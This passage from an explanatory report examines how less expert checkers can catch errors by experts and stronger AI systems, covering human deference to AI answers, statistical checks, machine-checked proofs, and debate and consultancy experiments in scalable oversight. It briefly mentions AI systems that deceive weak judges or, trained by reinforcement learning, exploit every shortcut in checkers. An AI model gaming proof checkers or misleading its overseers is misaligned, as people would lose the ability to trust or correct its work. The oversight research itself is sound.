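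The later experts were as well qualified as the first, so there was no capability gap here. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, so examiners working independently might also have made the mistake. But agreement among four experts is much weaker evidence when three of them know what answer to expect. Those three are partly like the followers of Goldman's guru, whose agreement adds no evidence.

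A crew member who sees an error in the cockpit may not mention it. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board published a study of 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's mistakes played a part. In 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor one another adequately or to challenge one another's errors. The captain was flying in more than four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take turns. We would expect this if first officers are more hesitant to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers.

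The study can't be used to estimate how often first officers stay silent, because it covered only flights that crashed and so left out first officers whose warnings prevented accidents. Captains may also take over when conditions are difficult, and some of the first officers probably didn't notice the error. Still, a first officer can read an altimeter as well as a captain can, and more flight training won't help one who sees the problem and says nothing.

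### Whether deference is rational

Deferring to an expert is often sensible, because experts are usually right and an objection from someone who knows less is often wrong. Suppose that an expert makes an error in 5% of claims, and that a checker detects 30% of errors, roughly the rate at the BMJ, and wrongly objects to 10% of sound claims. The result for 1,000 claims would be:

| | Checker objects | Checker says nothing |
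|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims (50) | 15 | 35 |
| Sound claims (950) | 95 | 855 |
| **Share of claims that are wrong** | **14%** | **4%** |

The probability that a claim is wrong when the checker objects is

(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.015 / 0.11 ≈ 14%.

Reversing the expert on every objection would correct 15 wrong claims but spoil 95 sound ones, while ignoring every objection would leave all 50 errors in place. The sensible response is to investigate the objections. An investigation that settles the matter is worth doing whenever its burden is less than about a seventh of the harm an error would cause.

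When the checker raises no objection, the risk of error falls only from 5% to about 4%, so anyone who relies on a claim that has passed this check is still relying mainly on the expert. The checker's approval might make people feel much safer than a reduction of one percentage point justifies.

These numbers depend heavily on how often the author errs. An objection from this checker triples the odds that a claim is wrong, so a claim the checker objects to is probably wrong only if the author errs more than a quarter of the time. When the author errs 5% of the time, one objection raises the probability of an error to 14%, two independent objections raise it to 32%, and three raise it to 59%. Several weaker checkers can therefore give good reason to doubt an expert, but only if they object independently.

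The calculation also shows that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to report. After any single objection, this checker should think that the expert is probably right. But if the checker keeps quiet for that reason, nobody will investigate, and the detection rate falls from 30% to zero. Similarly, first officers who suspect a mistake may reasonably think that the captain knows better, but they should still speak up, because even a suspicion that is probably mistaken is useful information.

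If a referee softens a report because the author is eminent, and the editor then gives the author the benefit of the doubt for the same reason, they have counted the author's reputation twice. The editor already knows who wrote the paper and needs the referee to assess its contents.

Readers can also reasonably let an author's reputation affect how long they spend on a puzzling step. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos mention earlier interviews in which several mathematicians said they might check for longer before rejecting a step in an expert's proof than in a student's. An expert's odd-looking step is more likely to be right, so readers have more reason to suspect that they have misunderstood it. This kind of respect leads to more checking, whereas Voevodsky's readers seem to have stopped checking.

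Finally, the expert's 5% error rate is good evidence if it comes from claims that people checked thoroughly or that later succeeded in practice. But if checkers have been deferring to the expert all along, they will have found few errors, and the expert's record will look better than it should. Schön's reputation at Bell Labs grew this way for a time.

### Checking an AI system that is usually right

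An AI system that is usually right creates the same temptation. Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four difficult two-choice questions, one each about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an AI model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it directly beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

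Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model. That is a large improvement, but they would have scored 75% if they had simply accepted the model's original answers. The published figures allow us to work out roughly where they gained and lost:

| | Participant's final answer right | Participant's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's original answer wrong (192) | 72 | 120 |
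| Model's original answer right (576) | about 473 | about 103 |

The participants had a detection rate of about 38% and a false alarm rate of about 18%. They avoided 72 of the model's errors but did not accept about 103 of its correct answers. The model's original answer was wrong about 41% of the time when a participant departed from it, compared with 25% overall. Their disagreement was therefore some evidence of an error and would have been a good reason to ask an expert, but it wasn't strong enough to justify overruling the model.

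Even 38% overstates how often participants caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had itself supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 40 others, participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions, combining answers to different questions, or both. This is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues point out that the method would probably fail against a system that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

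Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it, which is a simple form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers' planned test found no significant benefit. However, they were significantly more accurate than the others when the model's original answer was wrong, and they moved less towards the model's answer overall. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare accuracy when the model was wrong, so this result needs repeating, but it suggests that people defer less when they have read a serious case for the alternative.

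In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to evidence. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged that when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of its suggested questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

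On average, these participants became more confident in a wrong answer after researching it, when they should have become less confident. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right. Their explanations suggest why research didn't lower their confidence in wrong answers. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A non-expert who spends 20 minutes reading about surgery may find plenty of true statements that fit a wrong answer.

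Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they scored 73% on average. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. This group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. But if the result is typical, seeing the model's answer hardly improved people's accuracy, and it left the researchers without an independent opinion.

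### A success that may have involved little checking

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned an AI model did better on exam questions than either the people or the model did alone. The participants credited techniques such as cross-examination. But when Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts, they found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. People did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

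A simple strategy could explain much of this: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept what the model suggests. Suppose that a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. The person will score 55% alone. If a model gets 70% right, including 70% of those the person doesn't know, the two together will score

40% + (60% × 70%) = 82%.

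The pair does better than either member alone, even though the person found no flaws in the model's reasoning. The gain comes entirely from questions that the person could answer and the model couldn't, so it shrinks as models improve.

The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People probably ask more questions when a problem is hard, so long conversations could accompany wrong answers even if the conversations help. The difficulty of the problem might also explain why people who restarted the conversation did worse. Bowman and colleagues had recommended restarting because the assistant tended not to contradict its earlier mistakes. On their other task, about stories that participants had no time to read in full, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and success. Participants could not already have known those answers, so some may have been checking the model's claims.

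To show that a method of oversight works, a study should find that people do better with a model than they do alone, and better than they would by accepting whatever the model said.

### Hidden names, blind second opinions and a duty to speak up

Hiding the author's name is the obvious remedy for status bias, and the experiment with the Nobel laureate suggests it would make decisions fairer. Boudreau found that attempts to improve peer review often change reviewers' behaviour more than their judgements, but that their judgements are affected by which information they notice most. Reviewers easily notice a name at the top of a manuscript, so it may affect their judgement.

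There is less reason to expect that hiding names will help reviewers find errors, since it made no difference at the BMJ. Reviewers in a small field may also guess who wrote a paper. Hiding a name also removes information about how often that person has been right. A journal could keep that information by showing reviewers the name after they have written down their objections. Delaying the name would be harder with AI, because people who check a company's AI system generally know what they are checking. Recchia and colleagues add that a checker who never sees the system's answer may still be biased by guessing what it would be.

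A blind second opinion removes the influence of an earlier verdict. In fingerprint analysis, for example, the second examiner compares the two prints without knowing what the first examiner decided. If only matches were sent for verification, the second examiner could guess the verdict, so the laboratory also has to send some pairs that the first examiner judged to be different.

The figures from the freelancers show what this could achieve with AI. Suppose that a model is right on 75% of two-choice questions, an unaided person is right on 73%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 62% of the questions, and the shared answer will be right 89% of the time. The other 38% or so will contain nearly three-quarters of the model's errors, so an expert could concentrate on those questions. In practice, the same questions are likely to be hard for both, which would reduce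 the benefit.

This remedy works badly when the capability gap is wide, because the second person has to be able to reach an answer independently. The online participants who could not look anything up were right only 55% of the time before they talked to the model, so comparing the model's answers with theirs would be little better than comparing them with coin tosses. Most checkers could not produce their own answer for a new proof or an unfamiliar experiment, and could only examine the one they were given.

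A duty to speak up requires less of the checker. The transportation safety board recommended that airlines give crews practice in challenging captains' errors, and airlines now commonly train first officers to state their concerns and captains to welcome them. In the example of the expert who errs 5% of the time, having checkers speak up means accepting about six false alarms for every error caught. These are a small burden in a cockpit, where a first officer can say "we're too low" in a second and the captain can look at the altimeter. They are a much greater burden when each objection takes a specialist a week to resolve, and people may soon stop listening to checkers who are often wrong.

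A duty to speak also can't help a checker who has noticed nothing, but explicit instructions to look for errors may. When Alharbi told the AI reviewers to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and the claims about figures with the figures, they found 22.2% of the planted errors instead of 12.1%. They had earlier missed errors because they weren't checking for them, and had shown no sign of deferring to famous authors.

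## Tests that a less expert checker can carry out

Explicit instructions can help human reviewers as well as AI ones. If experts decide in advance what to look for and turn that into questions a beginner can answer, beginners can find faults that more experienced reviewers miss.

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each read one manuscript using COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT, which is a guideline for what such a report should contain. The tool covers eight parts of the report, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence and what harms patients suffered, and breaks each into specific points that the reader marks as present or missing. The novices also compared the manuscript's main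 outcome with the one in a public trial register, because researchers who switch the main outcome after seeing the data can pick one that came out well.

The manuscripts came from 24 medical journals, which had already sent each one to an average of 2.5 of their usual reviewers. Two specialists in systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, each judged every manuscript separately to establish the right answers.

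| | Novice with COBPeer | Journal's usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, incomplete reporting | 86% | 20% |
| False alarm rate, incomplete reporting | 39% | 23% |
| Detection rate, switched main outcome | 61% | 11% |
| False alarm rate, switched main outcome | 23% | 2% |

Experienced reviewers might have done as well or better with the same tool, so these figures don't show that novices are better checkers. The journals' reviewers had a whole paper to assess, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for missing information. The novices had a single task, had been trained for it, and knew they were in a study. They also weren't laypeople, since 89% were physicians and about two-thirds had some training in appraising trials.

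Even so, the journals' reviewers did surprisingly badly. Across all nine parts, they raised concerns about 19% of the faulty items and 20% of the sound ones, so an editor could not have used their comments to tell which items were faulty. The novices raised concerns about 84% of the faulty items and 37% of the sound ones. A novice's objection therefore multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.3, and 59% of the novices' objections were right.

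The novices seem to have done better on items where the tool left less to their judgement. Checking trial registration mainly meant looking for the registration details. They found 16 of the 18 manuscripts that were faulty on this item and raised 5 false alarms on the other 101. On the reporting of harms, they objected to 113 of the 119 manuscripts, and 44 of those objections were wrong. The tool counted an item as incomplete if a single point was missing, whereas the specialists did so only if the gap would be a real obstacle to a systematic review. Deciding which missing details matter takes expertise that the tool did not provide.

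Chauvin and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could screen manuscripts for completeness, leaving senior reviewers to concentrate on the substance. A checklist is especially useful for catching omissions, because it tells readers what should be there even if they don't already know. The seven errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions.

### Impossible averages and inconsistent p-values

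A reader can find some errors using only arithmetic, without seeing the data or knowing the subject. Suppose 20 people each rate a film with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average rating as 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.48, so the paper must contain a mistake, perhaps in the average or in the number of people.

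Nick Brown and James Heathers named this check GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and applied it to recent psychology articles in *The GRIM Test* (2017). They could test 71 of 260 articles. Of those 71, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting problem. The other 12 articles were not necessarily better, because researchers who share their data may be more careful than those who refuse.

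The test works best for small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about four in five averages that somebody had replaced with an arbitrary number. With 50 people it would catch half of them. With 100 or more it would catch none, because every two-decimal average is possible.

GRIM also causes false alarms if the reader misunderstands what the authors averaged. If each of the 20 people had answered three questions, their 60 whole-number answers could add up to 209, and 209/60 rounds to 3.48. Rounding can also mislead the reader. Sixteen ratings that add up to 50 have an average of exactly 3.125, which some programs print as 3.12 and others as 3.13. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) discusses borderline failures and misuses of the test,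 with examples from journal debates and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Anyone can do the division, but a checker has to read the methods section carefully to know whether the test applies.

A program called statcheck does a similar job for significance tests. Psychologists usually report such a test with a statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the third, so statcheck can recalculate it. For example, if a paper reports a t statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, statcheck will flag the error, because p should be about 0.055. The error matters because psychologists conventionally call a result significant only if p is below 0.05.

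In a 2016 paper, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the articles statcheck could process contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight contained an inconsistency large enough to change whether a result was statistically significant.

Statcheck sometimes flags results that are correct. Researchers who expect an effect in one direction may use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value. In the example above, a reported p of 0.028 would then be correct, but statcheck may flag it if the article doesn't say that the test was one-sided. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards, and statcheck can flag these too. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with checks by hand and put its false alarm rate at no more than 4%, though critics thought that this understated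 the problem with adjusted values. The dispute became public in 2016, when a researcher posted automatic statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer. With that many reports, even a low false alarm rate means that many authors are wrongly accused in public. The German Psychological Society objected, partly because some of the supposed errors were false alarms.

### What students found in other people's data

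Many errors can't be detected from the published text alone. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper to argue for cuts in public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. In 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and Herndon saw that a formula for an average stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

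Anyone who uses spreadsheets can recognise that mistake, no matter how eminent the people who made it. A far more experienced economist without the file could have suspected that the result was wrong but could not have found the error in the formula. The paper appeared in conference proceedings that did not go through ordinary peer review, so the case is not evidence that referees overlooked the mistake.

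Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, recalculated the average growth rate as 2.2%, and the rows missing from the formula explained only 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from leaving out some of the available years and from giving every country equal weight. One bad year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years of growth in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended the weighting. Access to the file settled the spreadsheet question, which took the least expertise, but not how economists should average countries with different amounts of data, which affected the result more.

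In December 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a prominent political scientist at Columbia. It reported that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could change voters' views of same-sex marriage for months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, graduate students at Berkeley, admired the study and tried to build on it with a similar one, but far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported. They contacted the company they believed had run LaCour's survey, and it had no record of the project.

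Broockman and Kalla then examined LaCour's public data with Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale. The voters' supposed first answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in an older national survey, and their later answers changed far too regularly for real people. Green, who had not handled the original data, asked *Science* to retract the paper, which it did in May 2015.

Broockman and Kalla were at least as capable as LaCour. They had the same kind of training, and they knew from their own attempt what response rate to expect. The gap was in status, because their report threatened a paper in a leading journal with a famous co-author. But someone who knew less could have done most of what they did. For example, a clerk could have telephoned the survey company. Like the physicists who matched Schön's curves, they succeeded by comparing the work with something outside it,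 which a referee who has only the manuscript can't do.

### Checking every step of a proof

In mathematics, a machine can do nearly all the checking. Thomas Hales turned to formal proof out of frustration with human referees. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof ran to about 300 pages and depended on long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees, who worked for several years and then stopped, reporting that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct but could not certify it.

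Hales then led a project to write the whole argument as a *formal proof*, which a small computer program can check step by step. Every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. For example, one rule lets you conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". The checking program, often called the kernel, confirms that each line obeys the rules. It doesn't have to discover the proof or understand its purpose. Mistakes in the much larger programs that help to write the proof do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

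Writing a proof in this form used to take enormous effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the Kepler project finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems have since made such proofs far less work to write. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

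Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, turned to formal proof because he worried that people trusted him too much. In December 2020 he asked volunteers to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, which was essential to their new theory of "liquid" vector spaces. The argument was so intricate that he wasn't entirely sure of it, and he suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Voevodsky described the same situation, but Scholze noticed it in time.

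In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Johan Commelin and other volunteers split the proof of Scholze's theorem into many small statements, so that someone could prove one of them in Lean without understanding the rest. They confirmed the part that worried Scholze most within about six months and finished in July 2022. Scholze's original argument was right apart from minor imprecision. The team included able mathematicians and could ask Scholze questions, so these weren't novices checking an expert on their own. But many of the contributors could not have vouched for the theorem by reading the paper.

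### Whether the formal statement means what people think it means

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. People must still make sure that this statement is the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that goes wrong in one line. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

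aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, so the author would soon discover this mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the author can prove it and the kernel will accept the proof. The Yang–Mills committee caught this kind of weakness in OpenAI's first formal theorem.

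Sometimes nobody has compared the theorem stated in the Lean code with the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that in about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed Lean might easily have assumed so.

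Comparing the statements can also be a large job. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Babai and colleagues used the original proof as an example of one too long for any person to read. To understand the formal statement, a checker would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. People may be tempted to delegate this job to AI as well. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a result about how fast computers can solve certain logical puzzles. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared the result's Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Copies of one model are likely to share its misreadings, so their agreement adds little evidence.

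Even if the two statements match, the written proof may differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but readers of the written version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

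### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Anthropic's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper explaining the argument. The capability gap was extremely wide, since no mathematician, including Alpöge, could follow the whole proof.

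A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared the proof correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the four things they had established:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
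2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other kernels that different people had written in different programming languages.

Only the first of these takes any knowledge of number theory, and experts had supplied it before the proof existed. The others take computing skill and a powerful machine. Using several kernels guards against a mistake in one of them. This is a real danger, since Lean's kernel had turned out to contain a bug earlier in the year. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, warns in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". Two of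 the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

Outsiders could repeat the work. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo, confirming that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and running a second kernel, all without errors. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, as saying that he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered, although neither he nor anyone else understood it.

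Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, and the kernels don't help them understand it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected digesting the argument to take some time. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove.

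In another proof by Claude, released in December 2026, an outsider can test the statement being proved as well as the steps. An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

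The words "Hilbert" and "closed" in that question are easy to get wrong. Mathematicians had found such operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s, so a theorem about those would not have been new. Without "closed", the answer is reversed, because every operator then has a suitable subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the definitions in the Lean file and confirmed that both conditions were there. Three kernels accepted the original proof, and when the audit deleted the condition "closed" as a control, Lean rejected the altered proof, as it should.

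Per Enflo, who had constructed one of the Banach-space examples, posted a paper in 2023 that claimed the opposite result for Hilbert spaces. Claude's proof shows that Enflo's conclusion is false, and a checker far less expert than Enflo can confirm this. The proof doesn't show which step of Enflo's argument is wrong, and finding that step still takes someone who can follow his argument.

### What lets an error through

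Each of these methods moves the expert judgement to an earlier stage, where specialists can take their time and others can correct them. The author then has to supply something the checker can work on. As with Freivalds' test, the result of the checker's part doesn't depend on how impressive the author is.

| Test | What experts settled in advance | What the author must supply | An error that passes |
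|---|---|---|---|
| COBPeer | What a trial report should contain | A manuscript and a registered plan | A bad design, fully described |
| GRIM | Which averages are possible | An average of whole numbers and the sample size | Invented ratings, correctly averaged |
| statcheck | How the p-value follows from the other figures | All the figures, in a standard format | A correct p-value from a biased sample |
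| Proof checker | The rules of logic and the definitions | A formal proof | A theorem that differs from the one people wanted |

The tests work poorly when one of these parts is missing. The novices objected to nearly every account of harms because the checklist didn't specify which omissions mattered. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean proofs partly because people who don't know Lean find it hard to tell whether a file proves what its author says. Authors can also refuse to cooperate, as most in effect did when Brown and Heathers asked them for data.

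Passing one test is little evidence against errors of another kind. Someone who makes up an average may fail GRIM, but someone who makes up a whole table of ratings and has a computer average them will pass. LaCour's data were of the second kind, and only a comparison with another survey exposed them. Similarly, a proof checker would have rejected Kempe's two colour swaps, but it does not test whether premises are true, so it could accept a derivation from the properties of the luminiferous aether, which does not exist.

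Authors also learn which tests to expect. Some psychology journals now run statcheck on manuscripts, so careful authors run it first and correct what it finds, which removes real errors from the literature. But readers can then infer less from a clean result about how careful the author was in general, because anyone can get one in a few minutes, and the remaining errors are increasingly ones that nobody has written a test for.

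## Experiments with weaker judges of stronger AI systems

Most AI work has no formal proof or test that an outsider can run, so researchers have studied whether a weaker judge does better with help from other AI systems, for example by reading an argument between two of them. They use questions whose answers they already know and deliberately put the judge at a disadvantage.

The simplest way to make a judge weaker than the AI systems is to hide a text from the judge. In experiments with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories, the AI systems can read the story and the judge can't. Because this limits the judge's information rather than their ability, success mainly shows that a judge can get evidence out of a better-informed system. It is weaker evidence that the judge could follow reasoning more advanced than their own. Other researchers use judges who haven't studied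 the subject in question, or a weaker AI model as the judge.

### Consultancy and debate

In *consultancy*, one capable system argues for one answer before a weaker judge:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and assign one to the consultant at random.
2. The consultant argues for that answer, whether or not it is right.
3. The judge asks questions and the consultant replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds.
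4. The judge chooses an answer.

Because the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. The judge's accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers the judge accepts.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent:

1. The researchers assign the right answer to one debater and the wrong answer to the other. Both are usually copies of the same model.
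2. In each round, both debaters write an argument. In many versions, neither sees the other's argument until the round is over.
3. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer.

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge only has to settle the points on which the debaters disagree. But the judge in these experiments also knows that exactly one debater is wrong. Goldman's novice had the same advantage over someone checking a single expert, and people who supervise an AI system don't normally have it.

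Early results favored debate when the judge couldn't see the text. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about QuALITY stories before human judges, who chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

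Khan and colleagues also varied the strength of the AI systems. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result (see *Confirmation bias*). Accuracy would have stayed the same if agreement had risen equally for right and wrong answers, so it must have risen more when the consultant was wrong. By contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. Much of debate's earlier success had apparently come from giving judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

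Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers force the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time. An AI system in ordinary use would usually argue for its own answer. Some later experiments therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### Debate experiments in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct what people already believe by asking them to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after reading debates, but fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

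In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with privileged access to the answers, debated such claims in three turns of up to 100 words each.

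About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This is evidence that debate can help without a hidden text. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

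Groups of human judges did better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even in larger groups. When similar AI judges discussed a question, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In groups of different models, those in the minority switched more often when they were wrong.

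Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with single AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the gap between judge and debater was small.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles. A model stronger than the judge proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. The table shows how much adding a critic improved the judge's score compared with open consultancy,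 which had no critic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

| Task | Stronger model (share of problems it solves) | Judge (share it solves) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
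| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. For the three pairs that benefited, the critic raised the judge's detection rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the false alarm rate.

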